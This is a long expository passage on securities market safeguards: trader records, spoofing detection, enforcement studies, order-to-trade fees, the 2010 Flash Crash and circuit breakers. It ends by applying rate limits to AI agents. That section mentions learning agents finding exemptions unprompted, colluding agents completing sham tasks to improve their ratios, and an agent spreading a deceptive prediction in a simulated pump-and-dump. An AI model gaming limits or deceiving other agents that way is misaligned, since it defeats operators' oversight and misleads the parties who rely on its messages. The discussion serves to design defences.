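### Records that connect an order to its owner

These rules work only if someone can find out whose agent sent the order. Regulated markets are unusually good at this, but they needed several arrangements to do it. The costs and gaps below are partly inferred, since they vary from market to market.

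| Arrangement | What it establishes | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered members | Which firm answers for a connection to the exchange | Licensing and supervision; everyone else must go through a member | The member may know little about its customer's program |
| Account identifiers | Which orders belong together | Traders reveal their strategies to whoever holds the data | One person may use relatives' accounts or several brokers |
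| Time-stamped order records | Which order came first and what followed it | Storage, and accurate clocks at every firm and venue | Clocks can be too coarse, and a record of actions doesn't give reasons |
| One regulator, or several that share data | Whether orders in different places form one scheme | Common formats and legal agreements | Venues abroad or outside the rules |

Brogaard and colleagues show how much these records make possible. Their data cover 127 shares on the Toronto Stock Exchange and several other Canadian venues from May 2010 to July 2011. Each order has its own number, a time and a code for the trader. The codes hide the traders' names but reveal when two orders came from the same one. To count as suspected spoofing, an order had to meet six conditions:

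1. The trader eventually deleted it.
2. It improved on the best price on its side of the book.
3. The trader placed it within a second after a "genuine" order on the opposite side.
4. It was larger than the genuine order.
5. The trader cancelled it within a second after the genuine order traded or was cancelled.
6. The trader made no trade in the same direction as the suspected false order during the second in which it appeared.

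The average share had about 128 such orders a day, and the genuine order traded in about five of them. Four of the conditions depend on the trader codes. The conditions are also so narrow that they would miss Sarao's orders, which did not improve on the best price, and most of Mingran Wang's, which came minutes before his real trades. Meeting the conditions does not prove intent.

The Canadian records are accurate to 10 milliseconds, but some programs cancel orders within a few milliseconds. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell whether a cancellation came before or after the trade it supposedly depended on.

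Identification rules also have to be enforced. Cornerstone Research counted 88 CME notices from 2018 to 2024 that cited Rule 576, which requires people who operate trading connections to identify themselves to the exchange. Another 137 concerned failures to keep or provide records. These rules also burden honest firms, and Martins Pereira argues that the EU imposes onerous requirements on all high-frequency traders regardless of what their strategies do.

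Azzutti identifies gaps in European cross-market supervision and access to data, and proposes EU-wide technology to monitor several markets together. That would help with a scheme spread across venues, provided the account identifiers match from one venue to another. If they don't, the regulator would see more orders, but they would still appear to come from unrelated people.

An account number identifies the owner of a learning agent but not the version that placed the order, and further training may have replaced that version by the time an investigator asks about it. The owner would need to save each version, along with its reward and the information it received, for anyone to rerun it and see why it cancelled the order.

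### Does enforcement deter manipulation?

US enforcement against spoofing increased after the 2010 ban, yet CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (2024) still describes the practice as pervasive. That description is an impression, and the number of penalties is not a much better measure of how common spoofing is.

In 2025, CME Group issued far fewer notices for disruptive practices, the category that includes spoofing. The total number of notices hardly changed, rising from 120 in 2024 to 127, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025*. Traders may have spoofed less, or spoofed in ways that CME's surveillance did not detect, or CME's staff may have spent more time on other violations. Recordkeeping notices rose that year, which fits the last explanation but does not establish it.

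CME's total number of notices fell 57% from 2019 to 2022 and then rose 84% in 2023. Misconduct probably did not swing that much, which is a reason not to read too much into one year's figures. Notices also lag behind conduct. For example, the one against WH Trading covered events going back to November 2022.

The SEC's record shows how far enforcement can fall for reasons other than better conduct. The agency brought 13% fewer actions in its 2025 financial year, according to an analysis cited in Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*, with a steep decline in the second half, after a new chairman arrived. NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* reports that actions against this group fell 30%, and that the agency filed 93% of that year's actions before the change of administration. Companies are unlikely to have become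 more honest just as the leadership changed.

A better approach is to apply the same detector to order records from before and after an enforcement action. Brogaard and colleagues did something close to this for 12 SEC announcements about stock manipulation, comparing Canadian shares also listed in the United States with shares listed only in Canada. American law protects the first group, so an SEC warning should matter more there.

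In the five days after an announcement, successful suspected spoofing in the American-listed shares fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to the others. That is about 2.4 fewer orders per share per day, against an overall average of 4.65, which would be a large effect. But many other things could have changed on the same days for shares with an American listing, and the study averages over only 12 announcements. At least one of them concerned a scheme to inflate the shares of tiny companies, not spoofing. Traders might also have switched to tactics that don't meet the six conditions.

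A second result also calls for caution. Brogaard and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing raises the effective spread, a measure of what traders pay to trade, by 65%. Combined with the first estimate, this implies that a single announcement cut trading costs by about 12% for five days. Yet the genuine orders behind successful spoofs made up only about 0.1% of trading volume. It seems more likely that something else also changed in those shares, although spoofing can affect prices well beyond its own trades.

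The researchers found a larger fall, of 1.26 standard deviations, around the passage of the Dodd-Frank Act. Their data begin on 3 May 2010 and their "after" period starts on 20 May, when the Senate passed the bill, so the "before" period is less than three weeks long. It also includes the Flash Crash, when a rush of cancellations could easily have looked like spoofing. They saw no noticeable change when the president signed the law in July. The law's explicit spoofing ban applied to futures, not shares, so any effect on these shares had to come from its other provisions or from fear of closer attention.

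This is thin evidence for a safeguard that regulators rely on heavily. It suggests that some traders become more careful for a few days after a warning, at least in ways a simple detector can measure. The data end four years before Coscia's conviction, and the study does not test whether prison sentences, or a fine as large as JPMorgan's, reduced spoofing for longer.

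## Charging for or capping orders: order-to-trade limits

An exchange can also make false orders more expensive without having to prove anyone's intent. Placing, changing and cancelling orders is usually free, so some exchanges charge traders who send many such messages but rarely trade. They measure this with the order-to-trade ratio, the number of messages per trade.

From September 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange allowed traders 70 free messages per trade and charged 0.05 kroner for each one above that. A trader who sent 10,000 messages in a month and made 100 trades, a ratio of 100 to 1, would get 7,000 free messages and pay 150 kroner, then about $26, for the other 3,000.

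In practice the trader might owe nothing, because Oslo exempted some messages. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) reports that an order did not count if it stayed unchanged for more than a second, and neither did a change that improved an order's price or size. If 4,000 of the trader's messages were exempt, the ratio would be only 60 to 1.

### Choices in the design

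An exchange first has to choose between a fee, which lets traders send as many messages as they are willing to pay for, and a hard cap, above which the exchange rejects messages. A cap that applies to cancellations is risky, because a market maker that reached it while prices were falling could not withdraw its out-of-date bids.

The exchange also decides which trades count toward the ratio. The Oslo exchange ignored executed orders worth less than 500 kroner, so traders could not cheaply lower their ratios by making tiny trades.

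If an exchange calculates the ratio monthly rather than daily, a trader can offset one hectic day with several quiet ones. A monthly ratio also protects poorly against sudden floods of messages. Under Oslo's rule, a trader who made 1,000 trades in a month could send all 70,000 of that month's free messages in one minute.

Several countries introduced fees at known dates, so economists could compare the affected securities with similar unaffected ones before and after. These studies mostly measured liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply people can trade.

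| Market and start date | Messages that counted | Free allowance | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, October 2009 | All orders for share futures and options | Up to a set ratio | Day | Spreads fell and depth rose |
| Italy, April 2012 | All orders entered | 100 per trade | Day | Depth fell 20 to 30%, spreads did not change |
| Canada, April 2012 | All messages | None | Month | Spreads rose 9% |
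| India, July 2012 | Algorithmic orders more than 1% from the last price, except market makers' | Up to a set ratio | Day | Little change |
| Oslo, September 2012 | Mainly orders cancelled or made worse within a second | 70 per trade | Month | No significant change |

### Where liquidity got worse

Italy's fee had the most worrying result, a fall in liquidity. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from five other euro-zone countries, for two months before and after the fee began. In the Italian shares, depth fell by about 20% at the best bid and offer, and by about 30% across the five best prices on each side. Trades also moved prices about 45% further. Depth fell by a similar amount when orders on rival exchanges were included, so traders had not simply moved their orders elsewhere.

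The fee was tiny, at most 2.5 cents per order and €1,000 per firm per day. A study by Consob, the Italian market regulator, found that only seven of roughly 90 firms had average order-to-trade ratios above 100 before the fee. Yet the market's average ratio, which had been between 30 and 200, fell to 10 or less. Friederich and Payne suspect that these few firms worried more about what the regulator might do next than about the fee.

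Consob had asked for the fee partly to prevent manipulation. Its head told the Italian Senate that suddenly cancelled orders could misrepresent the real depth of the market. Friederich and Payne give two reasons to doubt that the depth lost after the fee was fake. Depth fell even at the best prices, where a fake order is most likely to be filled. Real trades also moved prices further, which removing fake orders should not have caused. These are good arguments, although the euro-zone debt crisis was also unsettling Italian shares that spring and may explain part of the change.

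*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) studied the same fee, using German shares as the main comparison, and found no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Capelle-Blancard's daily data include spreads but not depth, and Friederich and Payne also found no change in spreads. Buyers of large blocks paid more, though someone buying a few shares may not have noticed any change.

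The body that polices Canada's markets used to bill traders for surveillance according to how many trades they made. When it began to charge for messages as well, high-frequency traders cut their message traffic by about 20%, according to *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019). As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, *Taxing high frequency market making* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2016) found that quoted spreads immediately rose 9% because high-frequency market makers pulled back. Retail traders' costs rose too. Traders did not know at first how the regulator would calculate the charge, so some of these increases may have come from uncertainty.

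### Where liquidity held up or improved

Oslo's fee seems to have done no harm, and Jørgensen and colleagues think its exemptions are probably the reason. They also report that traders responded to the fee. When a trader's order-to-trade ratio in a share was above 50 in May 2012, it was on average 36% lower in September, the fee's first month.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because traders selected for an unusually high ratio in one month will tend to have a lower one later, whatever the exchange does. Ratios that started below 50 rose by an average of 54% over the same months, which fits this explanation. The average ratio across the exchange had also fallen from 24 in autumn 2011 to 17 in the first five months of 2012, a period almost entirely before the exchange announced the fee, and it hardly changed afterwards.

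The shares most exposed to the Oslo fee showed no significant change in spreads, volatility or depth. But the depth estimate with the most controls is a fall of about 48,000 kroner, a little under a fifth of the exchange's average depth, with a margin of error about twice that size. The data are therefore consistent with a fall as large as Italy's.

No trader had paid the Oslo fee by the time of the study. Traders may have changed their programs to avoid it, or the exemptions may have been so generous that few would have owed it anyway. One trader's order-to-trade ratio in one share had reached 944 in May, but that figure includes messages the exchange would not have counted.

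India tried two fees. In 2009 the National Stock Exchange found that some members were sending huge numbers of orders that rarely traded, which slowed the system for everyone else. It introduced a fee that applied to all traders and all orders in share futures and options. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas compared futures on 39 shares with 39 similar shares that had no futures in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*

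The average order-to-trade ratio in the futures fell by about 4, from roughly 26. Half the quoted spread fell by about 0.06 percentage points, from 0.19% of the price, and depth rose by about 15%. Traders who supplied liquidity also lost less to price moves just after their trades, which suggests that the orders no longer being placed had been hindering them. Some activity moved to the underlying shares, where there was no fee. Almost every measure of liquidity improved, though the comparison is imperfect because futures and ordinary shares trade in different markets.

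In 2012 the Indian regulator ordered a more selective fee because it was concerned about the growth of algorithmic trading. The fee exempted market makers and every order within 1% of the last price. Traders responded by placing fewer orders outside the 1% band. The overall order-to-trade ratio did not fall, and most measures of liquidity stayed the same.

### Why honest traders have high ratios

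In most of these markets, the traders with the most to lose from a message fee were probably market makers. Khomyn and Putniņš (2021), in *Algos gone wild*, model how many messages an honest one sends. It changes its bid and its offer whenever it makes a trade or sees news that affects what the share is worth. If it quotes on M exchanges, makes T trades an hour in total and sees relevant news U times an hour, then

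ratio = 2M × (U + T) / T

With 10 trades and 100 pieces of news an hour, a market maker on one exchange has a ratio of 2 × 110 / 10 = 22. If it quotes the same share on ten exchanges, the ratio is 220. If trading then slows to five trades an hour, the ratio rises to 420. Throughout, the market maker is just as honest and its quotes are just as useful to other traders.

The model also explains why small exchanges have higher ratios. The market maker sends about 220 messages an hour to each exchange. An exchange that handles 40% of the market maker's ten hourly trades receives 220 messages for four trades, a ratio of 55. One that handles 5% receives the same 220 messages for an average of half a trade, a ratio of 440.

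American data from 1998 to 2018 broadly fit the model. The average ratio was about 17 for shares but 349 for exchange-traded funds, which typically hold a basket of other securities. The price of each security in the basket affects what the fund is worth, so market makers have far more reasons to change their quotes. Ratios were also higher for volatile and thinly traded securities. The ratio rises more slowly with the number of exchanges than the formula implies, apparently because market makers do not copy every quote to every exchange.

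A uniform limit is therefore hardest on securities that already have few willing traders, and on volatile days, when people most need someone to trade with. It also discourages depth away from the best prices. An order three price steps from the best price needs updating about as often as one at the best price but rarely trades, so withdrawing it is an easy way to lower the ratio. This fits the Italian result, where depth fell more across five prices than at the best price alone. Direct Edge, an American trading venue, scrapped its own scheme in 2012 after three months and, Friederich and Payne report, said the scheme might have discouraged traders from posting orders at several prices in less active securities.

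India's first fee was about as crude as Italy's, but liquidity improved in India, so crude design alone doesn't explain the harm in Italy. The better explanation is that the two fees affected different traders. In India, the exchange had found a specific problem, and most of the fall in the ratio came from a mixed group of retail traders and informal fund managers, not from institutions or professional trading firms. In Italy, the fee affected a handful of very active firms that seem to have been supplying much of the market's depth.

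Khomyn and Putniņš suggest comparing each order-to-trade ratio with the ratio that honest market making would produce for that security on that day. They found that 17% of 715 combinations of share and day in November 2018 were above this benchmark. A ratio above it is only a reason to look more closely, because the benchmark assumes that market makers watch a single outside price, and real ones watch many.

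### A spoofer can have a low ratio

These studies measured changes in message traffic and liquidity. None measured manipulation, and a fall in messages is not evidence that spoofing fell.

The spoofing cycle in the first section takes five messages: two false bids, one genuine sale and two cancellations. It produces one trade, for a ratio of 5 to 1. The honest market maker above, with a ratio of 22 on a single exchange, would reach any limit long before the spoofer.

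Oslo's exemptions would even have covered some spoofers' orders. Mingran Wang left each of his false orders open for about four seconds, and each one improved the best price, so if he had traded in Oslo, the exchange would not have counted them toward his order-to-trade ratio.

A ratio is more likely to catch spoofers who constantly change their orders, as Navinder Sarao did more than 19,000 times on the day of the Flash Crash. But the fees were far too low to deter them. At Oslo's rate, Sarao's changes would have cost at most about 950 kroner, or $165. Michael Coscia made roughly $3 for each large false order, and Italy's highest rate would have taken about 1% of that. A fee large enough to make spoofing unprofitable would probably drive out market makers first, because they send many more messages for each dollar they earn.

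The ratio can still help investigators decide where to look, although in the *TradeGauntlet* simulations it also flagged some honest market making.

### The European rule

The European Union made such limits compulsory. An early draft of the law, which Friederich and Payne quote, required exchanges to have systems "to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions". The details are in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566, usually called RTS 9, which took effect in January 2018.

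As adopted, RTS 9 requires a trading venue to calculate the ratio for each member and each security at least once per trading session. The formula is total orders divided by total transactions, minus one, so 10,000 orders and 100 transactions give 99. The venue must calculate the ratio both by number and by volume, and it sets the maximum itself. Cancellations that follow the use of a kill switch do not count, so using one to stop a faulty program cannot put its owner over the limit.

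Measuring the ratio by volume makes large false orders more visible. In the example, the spoofer displayed 3,000 shares to sell 200. But a market maker that replaces a 300-share quote a hundred times for each trade displays far more volume than the spoofer, so this version of the ratio doesn't distinguish between them either.

### Rate limits for AI agents

A rate limit caps how many messages an AI agent may send in a given time. The trading evidence suggests that such limits can protect a shared system from overload, as India's first fee did, but do little to prevent deception. One false message may be enough to deceive, as in Li and colleagues' simulated pump-and-dump, where a public prediction drew in a buyer.

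A badly designed limit can also make honest agents easier to exploit. Suppose one agent tells others how much stock is in a warehouse. If the stock changes after the agent has used up its messages, it can't send a correction, and the others will act on old figures. Another agent that knows the true figure could profit from that, much as fast traders profit from a market maker's out-of-date quotes. Corrections and withdrawals should therefore get through even after an agent reaches its limit. The system should still record them, because a spoofer also depends on withdrawing offers freely.

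Before setting a limit, the operator should find out which agents send the most messages and why. A single limit for all agents would mainly restrict those whose information changes quickly. The operator would do better to compare agents that do the same job under similar conditions, and to treat an unusually high count as a reason to investigate.

An operator could also limit messages per completed task, which is closer to an order-to-trade ratio. Agents might then complete trivial tasks to improve their ratio. A minimum task size, like Oslo's 500 kroner, would make this take more work, but it would not stop two colluding agents from completing sham tasks for each other. Agents will also shift messages into any exemption, just as Indian traders moved their orders inside the 1% band. A learning agent could find the exemption without being told to look for it.

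The limit should apply to all of an owner's agents combined, or the owner can split messages among them. If the aim is to stop floods of messages, the limit also needs to be measured over a short period. A hard limit works regardless of what a learning agent has learned, whereas a fee, like a fine, has to be built into the agent's reward to work.

The operator can test a limit by applying it to only some groups of agents. The operator should measure how long honest agents in each group act on out-of-date information, and plant some deceptive messages to see whether fewer succeed under the limit. The number of messages will almost certainly fall whether or not the limit works, so it is not a useful measure.

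## Pausing the whole market: circuit breakers

A circuit breaker, unlike rate limits and fees that apply to each trader all the time, pauses trading for everyone at once, and only after the price has moved a long way. It can cover one security or a whole market. The pause, which lasted five seconds in the best-known case, is meant to interrupt a cascade and give traders time to reconsider.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

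On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. CFTC and SEC staff reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the report at length, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the report.

The crash was fastest in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which trades only on CME's exchange in Chicago. These are the main events in New York time:

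| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | Bad news about European debt has already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Bids in the E-mini total $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion that morning. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
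| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses trading for five seconds. Less than 1% of the morning's bids remain. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |
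| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop. |

The sell program was set to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. The program treated high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, but fast traders could also raise volume by passing contracts back and forth. If they raised it to 60,000, the program would try to sell 5,400, even though no more investors wanted to buy.

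The mutual fund company had sold 75,000 contracts before, but that sale took more than five hours. People entered some of the orders, and programs that took account of price and time entered others. On 6 May the sale took about 20 minutes. According to the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, the company and its broker apparently also gave the program the whole order at once instead of dividing it up.

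CME's pause was designed for a particular kind of cascade. Many traders leave stop orders, which tell the exchange to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next stop order. Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, gives the sequence just before the pause, as CME's chairman described it to the US Senate:

1. A stop order sold 150 contracts at 1,062 points and below, which took the price to 1,060.25.
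2. That price triggered more stop orders, which took it to 1,059.
3. Another stop order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056, where still more were waiting.
4. The price had now fallen six points, the most that CME's system allowed such a chain to move the E-mini, so the system stopped matching orders.

For the next five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody could trade. An auction then set a single reopening price of 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

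Individual shares had no pause that covered every exchange. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped together that some shares had almost no buyers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting company, at 2:46:10, but CME believes that orders went to other exchanges instead. At 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini began to recover, somebody sold Accenture shares for one cent each.

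Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. A market-wide circuit breaker existed but did not trigger. Duffy explains that the Dow Jones index had fallen just under 10%, and that at that time of day only a 20% fall would have stopped trading.

### Disagreement about the cause

The CFTC-SEC report describes the sell program as the trigger in an already fragile market, and says the fast traders' reselling helped make the fall worse. CME Group disputed the program's importance, pointing out that it made up less than 9% of trading while it ran, and less than 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall.

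Those percentages understate the program's effect, because total trading included the contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. A better comparison is with investors making lasting changes to their holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors together sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The program alone sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the whole gap. The gap might still have existed without the program, since some of the buyers probably bought only because the price had dropped.

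Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency traders, who together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The relationship between price changes and buying and selling stayed the same during the crash for these traders but changed for slower market makers. This is good evidence that the fast traders did not suddenly change strategy. They may still have made the crash worse, because their usual strategy included selling quickly when they held too much.

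These two accounts support each other less than they seem to, because the CFTC-SEC report relied partly on an early version of the work by Kirilenko and colleagues. Their data also contain only completed trades, not unfilled orders, so the study could not have detected a spoofer's influence.

The CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Sarao's false sell orders contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. According to Hedgeweek, a court order later found that his program's orders made up 20 to 29% of all visible sell orders, and that the program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. In a settlement, Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May (CFTC, 2016).

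Sarao's admission establishes that he manipulated prices that day, but not that he caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied the day's trading, down to the millisecond according to Fortune (2016), and concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash. According to *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they attributed it to a large, badly handled sell order in a market that was already under strain.

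The timing supports them. Sarao's program withdrew its sell orders about a minute before the steepest fall began, and withdrawing sell orders should not push a price down. His orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, which is closer to the argument of the CFTC's expert, the economist Terence Hendershott. *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes his conclusion that the program contributed to the order book's imbalance before the crash. Sarao perhaps made already poor market conditions slightly worse.

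### What the five-second pause proves

CME credits its pause with the recovery, and there are two good reasons to think the pause helped. It interrupted a chain of stop orders that was about to continue. The price also rose after the pause while the mutual fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, so the recovery did not depend on the program finishing its sales.

But nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. A circuit breaker triggers when the price has become extreme, and extreme prices often reverse by themselves. SPY, a fund that holds the same 500 companies and trades on the stock exchanges, turned upwards at about the same moment, although CME's pause did not apply to it. SPY is an imperfect comparison, because traders who buy the fund and sell the futures, or the reverse, keep the two prices close together.

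A presentation of the research by Kirilenko and colleagues ends with the open question of how the pause worked. The episode shows that a fast electronic market can restart in good order after a very short stop. Estimating how much a pause contributes requires many pauses and similar episodes to compare them with.

### Three kinds of circuit breaker

The broadest kind of circuit breaker stops a whole market. Under current American rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither fall stops trading after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

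A second kind of circuit breaker pauses trading in a single security. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, the Limit Up-Limit Down rule gradually replaced these pauses. It sets a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies, and blocks trades outside it. If trading cannot return inside the band within 15 seconds, all American exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes.

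If a share has traded at $100 for several minutes, its band runs from $95 to $105, and a sudden drop to $94 triggers a pause. If the price slides evenly from $100 to $94 over five minutes, the average is $97, which puts the bottom of the band at $92.15, so trading continues. A share can lose a fifth of its value in an hour this way without a pause, because the rule protects against sudden jumps and leaves slow declines to the market-wide breaker.

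In the third design, which the Tokyo Stock Exchange uses, the exchange gradually searches for a price during the pause. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) gives the example of Toyota on 13 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The shares had closed at 6,309 yen the day before. At 9:00 a.m. the waiting orders would have matched at 5,850 yen, which was too far below the previous close, so the exchange did not open trading in Toyota.

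The order book stayed open, so buyers who thought 5,850 yen was too low could enter bids, and the exchange widened the permitted range every three minutes. Trading began at 9:09, when the matching price had risen to 5,926 yen and the range had widened enough to include it. Trading could have begun earlier if enough buyers had arrived sooner.

American pauses also keep the order book open, but they last a fixed time. In both countries, a pause's effect depends on whether anyone uses it to enter orders against the price move.

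### Two studies with opposite results

Paused shares are nearly always more volatile afterwards than other shares. This is weak evidence about the effect of pauses, because whatever news caused the pause would have made the share volatile anyway. The two best studies deal with this problem differently and reach opposite conclusions about how pauses affect volatility.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, compared Nasdaq shares with their own past. Out of 1,513 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, they kept the 195 with enough trading before and after to measure accurately. They matched these with 1,755 price moves of more than 5% in five minutes that happened to the same shares, in the same direction, between January 2009 and May 2010, when no such pauses existed. For each measure, such as the spread, they calculated

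effect of the pause = (change around the pause) − (change around the matched moves)

where both changes start from an hour before the event. If the spread widened by 20 cents around a pause and by 16 cents around the matched moves, the pause accounts for 4 cents.

Volatility was about twice as high after a pause as in the matched events, and stayed high for about 30 minutes. Spreads were about 20% wider for an hour. Volatility was also higher in the half hour before a pause, which Hautsch and Horvath attribute to traders expecting one.

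Hautsch and Horvath also found benefits. Depth was about 25% greater shortly before pauses than in the matched events, which suggests that traders were more willing to leave orders open when they knew a pause would protect them. During the pauses, traders entered orders against the price move, and most of those orders were still there when trading resumed. Hautsch and Horvath conclude that pauses improve price discovery, the process by which trading arrives at a price that lasts. After sharp falls, though, there was little room for improvement, because prices in the matched events were already close to where they later settled.

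The way events were matched could explain part of the extra volatility. Until 2013 a share had to move 10% to be paused, but a move of just over 5% counted as a matched event. Some of the pauses therefore probably followed larger shocks than those in the matched events, and the paused shares would have been more volatile even without a pause. This mismatch could also explain some of the volatility before the pauses.

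Kasahara and Yamada used a quirk of Tokyo's rules, which set the limits in yen instead of percentages, so they did not need a period without pauses. Suppose the limit is 30 yen for shares that closed below 1,500 yen and 40 yen for those above. A share that closed at 1,490 yen pauses if it would open more than 2.0% away, while one that closed at 1,510 yen can move 2.6%. The first share is more likely to pause the next morning, even if the two companies don't differ in any important way.

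The data cover the 500 most valuable companies from January 2014 to March 2021. They include about 873,000 combinations of share and day, with 77,528 pauses at the morning opening. A limit one percentage point further away made a pause about 8.4 percentage points less likely. Kasahara and Yamada then checked whether shares with closer limits were calmer after they opened.

The researchers estimate that a pause lowered volatility over the next 30 minutes by about 31%. The effect faded but was still detectable after 90 minutes. In a simple comparison of paused and unpaused shares, pauses had appeared to raise volatility. Spreads narrowed by about 0.08 percentage points, while depth and the value traded did not clearly change.

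The method is sensitive to error because it turns small differences into large estimates. If a closer limit adds 8.4 pauses per 100 openings and each pause cuts volatility by 31%, shares with the closer limit will be only about 3% less volatile on average. Anything else that lowered their volatility by 3% would look like a large benefit from pausing. Kasahara and Yamada guard against this by comparing each company with itself over time and by adjusting for the minimum price step. But they excluded shares that paused again within half an hour, which probably include the cases where a pause worked worst.

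Order records from the Tokyo pauses show that, while trading was stopped, limit orders against the price move outnumbered market orders in its direction. Many of these limit orders offered a better price than the current matching price. About 14% of the initial move had reversed by the time trading resumed.

| | Nasdaq | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| When the pauses happened | During trading | At the morning opening |
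| Usual trigger | A move of 5 to 10% in minutes | An opening price 1.5 to 3% from the last close |
| Length | Five minutes | Three minutes in the median case, less if orders balance |
| Compared with | Similar moves before pauses existed | Shares with slightly different limits |
| Volatility over the next half hour | About twice as high | About 31% lower |
| Spreads afterwards | About 20% wider | Slightly narrower |

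Both results could be right. Delaying the opening of a large company's shares by three minutes is a much milder measure than stopping trading in a small company's shares in the middle of a plunge. The studies also measure different things. The Nasdaq comparison includes the effects of having a pause rule, such as traders hurrying to finish before a pause, whereas both groups in the Tokyo comparison are subject to the same rule. As Kasahara and Yamada acknowledge, neither study can separate the effect of the pause's design from the effect of the research method.

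The Tokyo study is the more convincing on its own question, because it has far more pauses and a better comparison group, but its results apply best to small moves at the opening. Pauses helped most in shares that rarely trade. They were less effective when protection matters most, calming shares less after overnight falls than after rises, and less when the whole market had moved sharply or the share had already been volatile. The likely reason is that a pause works by attracting buyers, and fewer people want to buy when everything is falling.

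### The rush to trade before a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both limits. On 7 January it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The market had been open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

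Someone with shares to sell who sees the index down 5% knows that if it falls another 2%, they won't be able to sell until tomorrow, so they sell now. Others do the same, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The Chinese limits were so close together that the first halt mainly warned traders that the second was near.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that this can happen without panic. Investors who have borrowed money to buy shares want to be able to sell if prices fall. As a halt becomes more likely, they sell some of their shares in advance, which leaves investors who are more pessimistic to set the price. In the model, the breaker lowers prices and increases volatility, which makes the market more likely to reach the trigger.

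The evidence from real markets is mixed. Hautsch and Horvath found higher volatility before Nasdaq pauses, which fits the theory. Kasahara and Yamada found no sign of a magnet effect in Tokyo, but they studied openings, and traders can't rush to trade before the market opens. The Chinese episode is striking but inconclusive, because investors were also worried that week about a weakening currency. The Shanghai market fell more than 5% on two more days that month, when the breaker was no longer in place.

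### When pauses multiply

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a sell-off in China. The SEC counted 1,278 Limit Up-Limit Down pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, so trading in many of them paused more than once.

Exchange-traded funds had the most trouble. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this reliably while some holdings were paused or had not opened. One large S&P 500 fund briefly fell about 26%, several times as much as the index. Some funds reopened after a pause at a poor price. The new price band formed around that price, so even a recovery could cause another pause.

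Each pause followed the rules for its own security, but those rules didn't account for how the securities depended on one another. American exchanges later changed how they reopen after a pause. Other exchanges must now wait for the share's listing exchange to reopen, and the listing exchange extends the pause if its auction would produce a price too far from the last one.

The fall of the British pound on 7 October 2016 involved a similar dependence between markets. In early Asian trading, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar and then recovered most of it within minutes. CME paused its sterling futures during the fall, but trading continued in the currency itself, which has no central exchange. A committee of central banks that investigated for the Bank for International Settlements concluded that the pause may have made matters worse. Some firms based their own prices on the futures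 price, so they had reason to stop quoting too when it disappeared.

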